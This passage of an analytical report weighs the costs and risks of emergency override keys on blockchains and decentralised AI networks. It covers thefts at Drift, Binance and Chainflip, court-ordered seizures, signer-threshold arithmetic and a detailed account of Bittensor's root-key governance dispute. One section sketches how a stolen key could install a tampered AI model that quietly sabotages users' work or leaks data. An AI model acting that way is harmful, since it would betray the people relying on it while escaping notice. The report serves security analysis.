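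The standing cost may not recur every year. A discount on a network's market value is naturally a single fall in price, whereas the chance of attack returns every year. If Tarn's signers cost it $40 million once, the key would save about $19.5 million a year compared with having none and would pay for itself in just over two years. The council's advantage over the signers holds up better, because the signers' extra speed would take more than sixty years to make up a one-off difference of $30 million.

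The formula also leaves out attacks that use the key itself. With the original figures, Tarn's council saves $9 million a year compared with having no key. A key that raised the yearly chance of a $400 million theft by 2.25 percentage points would cancel that saving.

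## How can an override key be stolen, compelled or misused?

Validators' software will carry out any properly signed instruction, so an attacker who controls an override key does not need a fault in the network's code, which is why critics call such a key a backdoor. A thief can steal the key or trick its holders into signing, and a court or government can compel them to use it. The holders can also use it for their own benefit or gradually treat more situations as emergencies. The cases below come from blockchains and companies that handle money.

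### Theft

Signers often approve instructions that somebody else has drafted, so a thief can get a harmful instruction signed by making it look routine, without copying anyone's private key. On 1 April 2026 attackers used this method to take about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift describing the attack as a "rapid takeover" of its Security Council's administrative powers.

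TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* reports that in late March the attackers persuaded council members to sign transactions containing hidden authorisations for administrative actions. They used a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which lets someone sign a transaction now and submit it much later. On 27 March Drift changed its council's setup so that any two of five members could act without delay. The attackers had also created 750 million units of a worthless token and traded it with themselves until Drift's price feeds valued it at about $1. On 1 April they submitted the signed transactions, made the token acceptable as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits and deposited hundreds of millions of units. They then withdrew real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes.

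Stolen access can cost more than faulty code. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK attributed $207.6 million of that month's $268.2 million in losses to wallet breaches. An ordinary wallet has no override powers, but thieves can attack the holder of an override key in the same ways they attack a wallet's owner.

Designers can limit what a stolen key can do. TRM Labs recommends a delay before administrative actions take effect, so that somebody has time to notice a bad one. An emergency pause must work immediately, but it hardly needs a delay, because a thief with a pause-only key can stop the network but not empty it. The thieves at Drift used the powers to accept new collateral and raise withdrawal limits, neither of which had to take effect instantly. A delay is a weaker defence for the power to move stolen funds,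 because rescuers need to act quickly and the power is just as useful to a thief.

### Compulsion

A court can order keyholders to do anything their key allows. In February 2022 a hacker stole 120,000 ether, then worth about $325 million, from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, and later deposited funds in software run by a company called Oasis. A year later the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to recover the funds, according to CoinDesk's *Oasis Exploits Its Own Wallet Software to Seize Crypto* (2023). Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* reports that Oasis added an outside party, probably the trading company Jump Crypto, to its multisig, and that this new signer upgraded the contract and took the funds. OODA Loop quotes Oasis as saying that the access existed "with the sole intention to protect user assets" from attack, but the court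 could still order Oasis to use it to seize funds.

Using a key can also create a target for legal claims. After Arbitrum's council moved the ether stolen from Kelp DAO to a locked address, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea tried to claim it. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, posted a restraining notice dated 30 April 2026. The notice cited three judgments worth about $877 million before interest and forbade Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network, to transfer the ether. Disobeying it would be contempt of court. According to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*, Gerstein argues that North Korea's hackers stole the ether, so it is effectively North Korean state property. If a court agreed, the money would go to earlier victims of North Korea rather than to the victims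 of the Kelp theft.

The DAO has no head office, but Bankless reports that the court allowed the lawyers to mail the order to members of the Security Council, large token holders and the legal entities behind the DAO.

A court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre has since given holders of the money stolen from Binance six weeks to hand it over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The article, published on 1 December, listed the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected. Arbitrum's token holders were still voting on whether to release their part of the money. If they had refused, the foundation could have faced an order to deliver assets it had no authority to move.

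In all three cases, the claimants were victims of theft or people who had already been awarded damages by other courts. Unlike a theft, a court order is also public and can usually be appealed. Even without an override key, a court could order a network's validators to block an account. But compelling two or three keyholders is much easier than compelling dozens of independent validators in different countries. Choosing keyholders from several countries helps only if no single country can compel enough of them to use the key.

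### Misuse by insiders

Keyholders could freeze a rival's account, sell their own tokens just before announcing a pause, or send recovered money to themselves. There is less evidence of such misuse than of theft, partly because people disagree about which uses are wrongful. Elem and Talmon list a case in which the issuer of the WLFI token blacklisted the entrepreneur Justin Sun, affecting $107 million. They classify it as an issuer controlling its own asset and do not say whether it was justified. The same disagreement arises over the accusations against a co-founder of the AI network Bittensor.

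A signature does not show whether the signer was deceived or dishonest, because it is the same in either case. Drift attributed its loss to a six-month North Korean intelligence operation, but Gizmodo reports that some observers blamed the team for "incompetence or worse".

The data on overrides also leave out much of the relevant evidence, because Elem and Talmon excluded frauds by projects' founders, some of whom use administrative powers to take their users' money. The analysis therefore counts the money that privileged powers saved but not all the money stolen with them.

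The usual protection is to require signatures from people with different interests. The staking service StakeWise gave its core team only one of the seven places on its emergency multisig, so a dishonest founder would have needed accomplices, any of whom could have exposed the plan. A public record of every use also helps, provided somebody can remove the keyholders or reverse their actions.

### Widening

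Each successful use of a key makes the next use easier, because the tools already exist and the next victim can ask for the same help. Elem and Talmon compare this with states of emergency. Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, and the government has a reason to continue because some legal provisions may depend on the declaration.

Arbitrum's council widened its use of emergency powers within seven months. In April 2026 it acted on ether stolen from Kelp DAO, and it later blocked new Stylus programs as a precaution against attacks that had not happened. By the end of October it was recovering funds for Binance, an outside company whose own systems had failed. Such widening is hard to resist because each action had a reasonable case behind it.

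After StakeWise recovered its stolen tokens, its team started a vote to give up the powers that had made the recovery possible. Designers can also rule out some uses in advance. For example, the Emergency DAO of the cryptocurrency exchange Curve can stop new tokens from being issued but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. Such a limit works only if the keyholders cannot replace the code that imposes it.

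### The dispute over access to encrypted messages

Governments and computer scientists have argued about similar keys since the 1990s, when the US government proposed an encryption device called the Clipper chip. A trusted third party would have kept copies of the keys needed to decrypt people's communications and released them to the police if they had legal authorisation. Industry and some US allies resisted, and the government abandoned the wider effort in 2000. The FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, later renewed the demand for access. Comey rejected the word "backdoor" and asked for a "front door, with clarity and transparency".

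*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that no backdoor built for the police could be safe. Several of its arguments apply to override keys. A stored key attracts attackers, and anyone who stole it would have the same access as the police. One of the paper's examples is Vodafone Greece, whose telephone switch had a built-in interface for lawful wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used it to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

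The switch handled unlawful wiretaps the same way as lawful ones, and a network's software will accept an override from a thief who has the same signatures as a rescuer. Binance's own systems similarly signed the attackers' withdrawals. According to Donnelly, another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387 million in the same way a month earlier.

Abelson and colleagues also argue that the police's demand for rapid access would make it impractical to keep the keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally would with valuable credentials. Emergency overrides face a milder form of this conflict, because a small group can split a key between them and still act within half an hour.

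The objection about secrecy applies less easily to override keys than to police surveillance. Surveillance works only if the suspect does not know about it, so the victims of misuse may never find out. Secrecy also makes security testing harder. On a public ledger, everybody can see when the keyholders use an override, and the keyholders can rehearse it openly. These advantages depend on the network disclosing that the key exists, and they did not help Drift's users during the critical 12 minutes.

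The damage from a stolen decryption key is also harder to contain. The key exposes all the old messages it protected, and nobody can make them secret again. A stolen override key affects a network's records only from the moment a thief uses it. The validators can then replace the key and may be able to correct the records. However, the older argument would apply in full to an override key that could decrypt private data or secret model weights.

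### How many signers?

Requiring more signatures makes a key harder to steal but slower to use. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of compromising each signer in a year, independently of the others, the probability of compromising exactly two signers of a 2-of-3 key is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, and the probability of compromising all three is 0.02³. Either is enough to steal the key, so the total risk is about 0.12 per cent a year.

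The same calculation gives the chance that enough signers respond to an emergency. If each signer has an 80 per cent chance of responding within half an hour, the chance that a 2-of-3 key works in time is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6 per cent.

| Key | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of acting within half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2% | 80.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 89.6% |
| 2-of-5, as at Drift | 0.38% | 99.3% |
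| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 94.2% |
| 7-of-9 | Less than 1 in 20 billion | 73.8% |
| 9-of-12, as at Arbitrum | Less than 1 in a trillion | 79.5% |

On these assumptions, a 3-of-5 key is safer and faster than a 2-of-3 key. A 7-of-9 key would miss more than a quarter of emergencies while giving far more protection than is realistically needed.

The tiny probabilities hold only if the signers are independent, and real signers rarely are. Three signers who work for one employer may be no safer than one, because a thief who breaks into the employer's systems can reach all three. The chance of theft is then back to 2 per cent, about 17 times the figure for independent signers.

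Even a small shared risk matters. Suppose each signer's risk is still 2 per cent a year, but a tenth of it comes from events that compromise all the signers at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. The risk for a 2-of-3 key rises to about 0.3 per cent. For a 7-of-9 key it rises from less than one in 20 billion to one in 500, and adding signers would not reduce it. Many signers can also be unavailable at once, for example if most of them live in the same time zone and the attack comes at night.

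In November 2026 a shared flaw apparently compromised a key held by a much larger group. Chainflip, a service for exchanging tokens between blockchains, protected its vaults with a signing key divided among 150 validators. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that 100 of them had to take part in each signature and that Chainflip replaced the key every three days. The signing key was not an override key, but it relied on the same principle.

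Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker registered as a prospective validator, which was enough to connect to the other validators' machines. The investigation indicates that the attacker then exploited a flaw in a networking library that the validators' software used, and copied enough key shares to sign alone. The first theft came less than 20 hours after registration. The attacker took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the two vaults.

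An automated monitor detected the first theft within eight minutes, but because it had produced false alarms, Chainflip had not connected the monitor to its emergency system. The emergency key replacement began 81 minutes after that warning and took less than 12 minutes. If it had begun immediately, it could have finished about ten minutes before the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault, although the attacker might have copied the new key's shares too.

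### Adding abuse to the cost

The expected-cost formula can include these risks if it has one more term:

Cost of abuse(*m*) = Σ Pr(*a*, *m*) × loss(*a*, *m*)

Here *a* is a kind of abuse, Pr(*a*, *m*) is its yearly probability under arrangement *m*, and the loss is the damage it would do. In the earlier example, having no key cost $20 million a year, while Tarn's council cost $11 million if its interventions always worked, or $19.4 million if they saved only the average share that Elem and Talmon found for councils. Now suppose the council holds a 2-of-3 key with root access, and a thief who obtained it could destroy the network's entire $2 billion value.

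| Tarn's key | Yearly chance of theft | Loss if stolen | Yearly cost if interventions always work | Yearly cost if they save the average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | None | None | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| Root access, independent signers | 0.12% | $2bn | $13.4m | $21.7m |
| Root access, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.30% | $2bn | $16.9m | $25.3m |
| Root access, one employer | 2% | $2bn | $51.0m | $59.4m |
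| Pause only, one employer | 2% | $5m | $11.1m | $19.5m |

If interventions always work, the root key is worth having as long as the yearly chance of theft is below 0.45 per cent. If they save only the average share, the limit falls to about 0.03 per cent, and even three independent signers are not safe enough. The pause-only key beats having no key in both columns, even with a single employer, because a thief could do little with it. Limiting the key's powers therefore does more for Tarn than improving the choice of signers, provided a pause is enough to contain an attack.

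These figures include only theft. Widening would add to them, because each intervention costs Tarn $5 million in disruption. Two unnecessary interventions a year would cost $10 million, more than the $9 million a perfectly effective council saves.

A network without an override key has problems too. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that part of the cryptography behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, was no longer safe. White explains in *Assume it's cooked* that nobody can repair Tornado Cash's contracts because nobody can change them. The foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money, about $491 million in total. The holder of an override key could have replaced the faulty part, but a thief with the same key could have taken everything without breaking any cryptography.

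### What AI changes

The thieves at Drift, Binance and Chainflip wanted money, but on an AI network a stolen key could also give a thief control of a capable system. If a thief with root access to Tarn made a tampered model official, the agents that loaded it might favour the thief's products, leak customers' information or sabotage their work. People usually notice when their money is stolen, but a slightly altered model could do harm unnoticed for months. A public ledger offers less protection against tampering, because it shows that the official model has changed but not how the new one behaves.

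Emergencies would also be harder to define, because people disagree about which of a model's answers are dangerous, illegal or merely embarrassing, whereas the theft of money is fairly clear. Keyholders could come to treat more and more answers as emergencies, and a government could order keyholders to change the model's answers.

AI tools have already helped attackers break into a company's systems. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports Binance's account of the attack, for which North Korea denies responsibility. The attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance detected the software and replaced the engineer's device, but the attackers had already learned enough about the development team to continue. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft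 to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), they also used fake recruitment interviews and compromised the company's internal AI tools, which helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026.

AI can imitate a person's voice, face or writing style, although this account does not establish that the attackers used it to impersonate anyone. In an emergency, signers may rely on a hurried call to agree on what to sign. AI also lets attackers approach every signer at once and search for faults in the signers' software more quickly. If this tripled each signer's yearly risk to 6 per cent, the risk for a 2-of-3 key would rise almost ninefold, to about 1 per cent, even with independent signers. Tarn's root key would then cost $31.7 million a year, and having no key would be cheaper even if every intervention worked.

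TRM Labs recommends that signers independently verify the full content of a transaction before they sign it, however convincing the person who sends it. AI could help signers understand a complicated instruction, but if they all relied on the same AI tool, an attacker who manipulated or compromised it could mislead every signer.

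## What happened in a decentralised AI network that had such a key?

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. Three keys together give their holders root access to it. The network has handled real money and trained real models for years, so it offers the most direct evidence of what an override key does in an AI network. That evidence comes mainly from a theft in July 2024, which led to a halt of the whole chain, and from the angry departure of the network's best-known AI laboratory in April 2026.

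Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, co-founded Bittensor. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) describes the network as a set of small markets called subnets, each devoted to one AI task, such as generating text or detecting deepfakes. There were 128 subnets in April 2026. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it, which is a different job from checking the ledger. Both groups earn newly created tokens, known as emissions.

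The network's main token is TAO, and each subnet also has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated trading pool. The network regularly adds new TAO to these pools, and a subnet's share of it largely determines how much its team and miners can earn. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) explains that from November 2025 this share depended on how much TAO people had put into a subnet minus how much they had taken out, smoothed over about 87 days. Selling a subnet's tokens therefore lowered its share, so anyone with a large holding could reduce the subnet's income without using a privileged key.

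### Who holds root access

Bittensor's *Governance* states that privileged operations go through the sudo module, which is controlled by a multisig of three Opentensor Foundation keys. The foundation is the organisation behind the network, and the keyholders are known as the Triumvirate. The page does not give the number of signatures the multisig currently needs. It mentions two of three only as the voting threshold in a planned replacement.

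A Senate used to be a formal check on the Triumvirate. Older Bittensor documentation describes a "bicameral legislature" in which the Triumvirate created proposals for the Senate to approve, and Yellow adds that the Senate consisted of the 12 validators with the most TAO staked. By mid-2026, developers had removed the Senate's code from the network, and there was no on-chain voting.

The Triumvirate also uses its key outside emergencies, because every upgrade of the network's rules requires it. Bittensor therefore shows what happens when a few people hold root access for everyday use. A key used only in emergencies might cause less suspicion, and each use would be easier to notice.

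### The halt of July 2024

According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), the theft began in May 2024, when somebody used leaked credentials to upload a counterfeit version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages. When users unlocked their wallets with it, it sent their private keys to the attacker, who waited almost six weeks before using them.

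The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline for 2 July. The attacker began emptying wallets at 19.06 UTC, and the foundation noticed an abnormal volume of transfers at 19.26. At 19.41 it placed the network's validators behind a firewall in what it called "safe mode", which stopped other machines from connecting to the chain and so halted all transactions. The attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million.

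The foundation probably did not use the root key to put the chain into "safe mode". It used a firewall, which controls connections between machines, whereas a root instruction would have entered the ledger as a signed transaction, and neither The Block nor Manifold mentions one. Most likely, the foundation ran enough of the computers behind the chain, or could direct the people who ran them, to cut them off from everyone else. On Flow, by contrast, independent operators had to agree to the halt. *Bittensor wallets drained* (Web3 Is Going Just Great, 2024) reports that the group behind Bittensor "unilaterally halted the chain", and contrasts this with the project's promise that no single entity would be a sole authority.

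The foundation responded quickly by the standards of other blockchains. It took 15 minutes from the first alarm, half the median that Elem and Talmon found for small groups of signers, but the thefts had already been going on for 20 minutes by then.

A separate intervention trapped some of the money. At 19.20 the attacker started sending stolen TAO across a bridge to Ethereum, and 3,000 TAO got through. Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, heard of the theft at 19.27 and had helped the bridge's operators close it by 19.31, ten minutes before the chain halted. The attacker did not realise this and sent another 10,000 TAO, worth about $2.5 million, into the closed bridge. Manifold said it acted so quickly mostly because it was in the "right place" at the right time.

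No account of the episode describes a rollback or a targeted correction. The foundation removed the false package, reviewed its code and asked exchanges to help trace the attacker. In principle the Triumvirate could have used root access to return any stolen TAO that was still on the chain.

The halt could not take back the attacker's copies of people's private keys. Once transactions resumed, the attacker would be able to empty a wallet as easily as its rightful owner could. The foundation advised affected users to create new wallets and move their funds as soon as the chain reopened. On 5 July, more than two days into a halt that also held up everyone else's transactions, ChainCatcher (2024) reported that the foundation was still trying to restore normal operation and looking for a way to protect the funds at risk.

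The 2024 halt is weak evidence for override keys because the foundation stopped the chain without one. For the same reason, removing the Triumvirate's root access would not, on its own, have prevented the foundation from halting the chain again.

### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for initial model training, Basilica for computing power and Grail for later refinement. Its founder, Sam Dare, had previously worked at the Opentensor Foundation. In March 2026 the company completed Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. More than 70 independent contributors had trained it on ordinary graphics processors over home internet connections. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) reports that this was possible because a new method compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of about 146. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,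 roughly level with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and far behind the leading models of 2026. Even so, it was the largest model anyone had trained this way, and TAO rose by about 90 per cent that month.

On 9 April Dare announced that Covenant was leaving. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he accused Steeves of keeping "effective control over the triumvirate" and of deploying changes without process or consensus. He also accused Steeves of four specific acts against Covenant, including suspending its emissions.

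Steeves answered these four accusations the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all their miners' rewards. He also said that his sales had affected emissions as anyone's would, and that he had no more privileges than an ordinary TAO holder. He did not respond to the broader claim about the Triumvirate.

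| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What the public ledger can show |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended Covenant's emissions | He cannot do so, and only sold tokens | Changes in emissions, sales and any root instruction |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | Nothing, because the channels were on Discord |
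| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | Dare had done this to his own channels | Nothing |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were small, less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The size and timing of the sales, but not the motive |
| He controls the Triumvirate | No reply | Which keys signed and when, but not who controlled them |

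The two accounts of what happened to emissions are closer than they look. Both men agree that Steeves sold tokens, and under the rules of the time those sales would have reduced Covenant's emissions. A deliberate suspension through root access would have left a privileged transaction in the ledger, and none of the coverage of the dispute points to one. This favours Steeves on the narrow question of whether he used root access to suspend emissions. The size of the sales is less clear. Fish, the owner of another subnet and a critic of Dare, said that Steeves had sold roughly 5 per cent of his holding. That is more than Steeves's own figure, though the two may be measured against different totals.

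Whoever controls the Triumvirate can suspend emissions, because root access can replace the rules that distribute them. Steeves's statement that he can't suspend them is true only if he does not control the Triumvirate, a question he left unanswered. blocmates' *Everything You Need To Know About the TAO Saga* (2026) reports that he gave up his role at the foundation in February 2026. That is evidence against formal control, but it doesn't show whether the signers followed his lead.

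The most specific evidence on this question comes from Tao Papers, an apparently anonymous site that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement with internal documents and an analysis of the ledger. According to Unchained (2026), the site claims that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 were proposed, first signed and deployed from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers added their signatures within minutes and without public discussion.

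Anyone can check the order and timing of signatures in the ledger, but linking a key or a server to a person takes other evidence. Where signatures came quickly, the signers may have reviewed each upgrade together beforehand, or they may have approved whatever Steeves sent them. In the second case, requiring several signatures gave users little protection against a mistaken or dishonest proposal.

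Gaspar concludes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations and adds that AI wrote Covenant's post. Neither point is strong, because Steeves does not mention the claim about the Triumvirate in his denial, and AI authorship has no bearing on whether the post's claims are true. Gaspar also discloses that he stands to gain from interest in Bittensor. TAO Daily, which covers the dispute in most detail, serves the Bittensor community.

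TAO Daily reports that Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement, and that the ledger records two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Investors in his subnets accused him of using a complaint about governance to justify cashing out. The sale gave him a financial interest in leaving, but he could still have been right about the Triumvirate.

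### The price fall and the abandoned subnets

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement and was at about $262 the next day, down 22 per cent. The tokens of Covenant's own subnets lost up to 40 per cent almost immediately, according to Gaspar. Bittensor had issued at least 10.5 million TAO by its first halving, a scheduled cut in emissions that Weiss (2025) covered in December 2025. The fall of $76 per token therefore cut the network's value on paper by roughly $800 million, about eighty times what Dare's tokens had sold for.

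This fall in price is the nearest thing to a market test of how much trust an AI network loses by having an override key, but it is a poor measurement. Traders learned at the same time that the network's most successful team was leaving, that the team's founder was selling, and that he accused Steeves of controlling the root key. Any of these could have lowered the price, which also had further to fall after the March rally. Bittensor's documentation had described the Triumvirate for years, so the key itself was not news. If the governance dispute contributed to the fall, traders were probably reacting to doubts about whether the three signers were independent.

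Covenant said it would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere, but the rest of the network did not leave with it. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes the owners of several other subnets, including Chutes, the largest, saying that they would stay. Some defended Steeves personally. Will Squires of Macrocosmos, which runs three subnets, said Steeves had funded Templar and hired its first team members. These owners knew both men, but they also depended on Bittensor's success and on emissions that the Triumvirate could change. Covenant-72B remained available to everyone because the company had published the model's weights under an open licence.

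Training on Bittensor continued without Covenant. By late April, a project called Teutonic had finished a model with 1 billion parameters and started one with 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. The larger model is less than a twentieth the size of Covenant-72B.

Steeves proposed letting token holders choose new management for the abandoned subnets. His broader proposal was "lock-based subnet ownership", later called conviction, in which control of a subnet depends on how many tokens people commit to it and for how long. TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* reports that the first locks went live in May, and *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes subnet ownership as open to challenge from July. Investors could now see in advance that an owner was preparing to sell, which might have helped those who lost money when Dare left. The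 change did not address Dare's complaint, because it made subnet owners easier to replace and left the Triumvirate's root access as it was.

### A switch for emissions

Less than seven weeks after denying that he could suspend emissions, Steeves announced a way for the network to do it. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* lists four grounds for blocking a subnet, with the operation due to begin on 26 May 2026:

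- The subnet has long destroyed all its miners' rewards and has no plan to bring miners back.
- It has no working code, and its owner uses a large stake to direct emissions to the owner's own keys.
- Its owner has abandoned it or never come forward.
- Its owner buys small amounts of the subnet's token to push up the price and attract emissions.

The announcement shows how quickly people with root access can create a power that nobody had before, though it does not show that Steeves had such a switch in April. The grounds for using it also leave a lot of discretion to whoever uses it. In mid-April, Gaspar counted 67 of the 128 subnets destroying at least 99 per cent of their miners' rewards, so more than half were at or near the first threshold. Their income would then depend on whether they had a "plan". Steeves described Covenant's subnets as not running and destroying nearly all rewards,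 which is close to the same ground.

Travis Millott, a supporter of Bittensor who posts as Tao Templar, thought the criteria were reasonable but objected that nothing controlled the people who would apply them. He asked for the power to expire at a specific block.

The day before the operation was due to start, unconst (2026) proposed a change to Bittensor's published code in pull request 2691, *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin*. Until then, the code had let either root or a subnet's owner turn the subnet's pool emissions on and off. The change would let only root, controlled by the Triumvirate, do so. This makes practical sense, because an owner who kept that power could presumably turn emissions back on after the Triumvirate had blocked them.

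An automated security review rated the change safe because it "narrows privilege". This is correct in the security sense, since fewer accounts can operate the switch and a thief has fewer to attack. But for a subnet's owner, it would mean that three keyholders at the foundation alone decided whether the subnet received new TAO. Earlier in May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* had described a different plan, in which owners would get a switch for their own subnets and a vote would decide when to block abusive ones.

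The pull request was still open on 7 June, so it had not changed the live network. In July Bittensor introduced an "emission gate", which sharply reduces the emissions of any subnet that falls below a level of demand set by the market. This rule can deal with idle subnets without anyone judging them individually, but an owner could avoid it by propping up the price.

### The planned replacement for the root key

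Bittensor intends to take sudo away from the Triumvirate. *Governance* (l0r1s, 2025) sets out the code for a two-stage system, and Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes how it would work.

Only appointed proposers, of whom there can be up to 20, can submit a proposal. The three members of the Triumvirate then have seven days to vote on it. The proposal advances if two vote in favour, and ends if two vote against or they reach no decision in time.

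The reviewers hold 32 seats, which are reassigned every 60 days. Sixteen go to the accounts with the largest stakes among those registered on the root network, and sixteen go to the owners of the highest-priced subnets that are at least 180 days old. An account that qualifies for both groups votes once, so there may be fewer than 32 voters. They have 24 hours to vote, but votes against the proposal can extend this to at most 48. If 75 per cent vote in favour, the change takes effect in the next block. If 51 per cent vote against, it is rejected. Otherwise, it takes effect when the voting period ends.

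With all 32 eligible voters in place, it takes 17 votes to cancel a proposal and 24 to speed it up. Because these thresholds are percentages of all eligible voters, a proposal still passes if 16 people vote against it and nobody votes for it. Somebody who controlled two of the Triumvirate's three votes and had one proposer's help could therefore change any rule unless 17 others noticed, understood the change and voted against it within two days.

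That would still be a stronger check than users have now. Every proposal would be visible for at least a day unless three-quarters of the reviewers chose to speed it up. But the reviewers could only block changes. They could not propose replacing a member of the Triumvirate, and if a proposer did, two Triumvirate members would have to approve the proposal first.

The plan would also make root access much slower in an emergency. All root instructions would have to pass both stages, so even if two Triumvirate members approved a repair within minutes, it could take effect the same day only if 24 reviewers voted for it. The attacker in 2024 had been emptying wallets for only 35 minutes when the chain stopped. The foundation might halt the machines directly, as it did then, but the new system would not govern that power.

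Bittensor's own pages have contradicted one another about whether this system is live. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), a draft last edited on 19 June, describes it as "live as of June 24th", five days after that edit. Developers had merged the code into a development branch on 9 June, but Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described it as unfinished two days later. The official plan, updated on 3 August, says that the system is not yet deployed and that the live network still uses sudo.

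The newest evidence is Bittensor's *Releases*, as the list stood on 11 November 2026. None of its 13 entries, dated July to October, activates the new system, and neither do the upgrades listed as upcoming. The list may be incomplete, but it is unlikely to omit the end of the Triumvirate's root access. The three keys therefore most probably still controlled the network in mid-November, well after the summer launch that Steeves had promised.

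Bittensor warns that even if the new system launches, its second stage "offers no additional check on the Triumvirate" until the review seats are filled. An account needs about 30 days of recorded stake to qualify for one of the sixteen seats reserved for large stakers, so those seats could stay empty for the first month unless recording begins before launch. In the meantime, the Triumvirate can use its root access to change or postpone the new system.

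## Should the key be public from the start?

Bittensor described its root key in its documentation for years, yet in April 2026 people were still arguing about who controlled it. This is partly because "public" can mean three things. A network can disclose that a key exists. It can disclose who holds the key, what it can do, when the holders may use it and each time they do. Or it can let anyone who meets a set condition trigger an emergency action. A network almost never has a good reason to hide a key's existence. Most of the details should be public too, although the signers' names and the alarm settings may need some protection. Letting anyone who qualifies trigger an emergency action is riskier and makes sense only for pauses.

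### Disclosing that the key exists

The main argument for disclosure at launch is consent. Anyone who buys credits on Tarn takes the risk that two keyholders will move them. If Tarn discloses this risk beforehand, people who object can stay away, and people who want a rescuer can join because of it. Elem and Talmon suggest that a strong override may even make a network more valuable to regulated businesses. The stablecoin issuer Circle already discloses its power in its terms, which describe "Blocked Addresses" and reserve the right to freeze the tokens in them.

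Early disclosure also lets users take the key into account when they decide what the network is worth. Suppose disclosing Tarn's key at launch would lower the network's value by $10 million, but discovery of a concealed key would lower it by $100 million, because users would wonder what else the founders had hidden. Concealment then costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. But using the key to stop an attack would reveal it, and Tarn faces a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack each year. The chance of at least one attack passes 10 per cent in the third year and reaches 40 per cent by the tenth. Founders who plan to sell their tokens early could still gain from concealment, at the buyers' expense.

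The $100 million is a guess, and late discovery is not always so damaging. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) reports that the Sui blockchain had been able to block addresses since April 2023, but that the public learned of this only when validators blocked the Cetus thieves' addresses in May 2025. After a heated debate, Sui's stakeholders voted to recover the money. Six weeks after the theft, developers of Aptos, a similar blockchain, added their own blocking function. But Sui's users learned of the power just as it had saved most of the stolen money. People would probably be less forgiving if they discovered a key because a thief had used it, or because it had frozen their own accounts.

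### Kerckhoffs's principle

An override key's security should not depend on hiding its existence, even though thieves cannot plan an attack on something they have never heard of. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, so that only the key needs to be secret. Many people have to know a system's design to build and run it, and replacing the design after a leak can take months. A key is a short piece of data that few people need, and they can change it quickly.

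The design of an override includes the code that recognises the key, the number of signatures required, the powers they unlock and any delay. Tarn can publish all of this, because a thief who has read it still needs two of the three private keys. If publishing the design would make the override easy to abuse, the design needs repair. Publishing the private keys, however, would let anyone sign. Kerckhoffs's principle does not settle whether to name the signers, because they are not part of the design and are harder to replace than a key.

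Publication lets people look for faults, but it does not ensure that anybody does. Bybit found Sui's blocking function in code that anyone could read, and few people had noticed it in two years. A network that wants its users' consent therefore has to describe its key in plain language where they will see it before they join.

### What Bybit found in 166 blockchains

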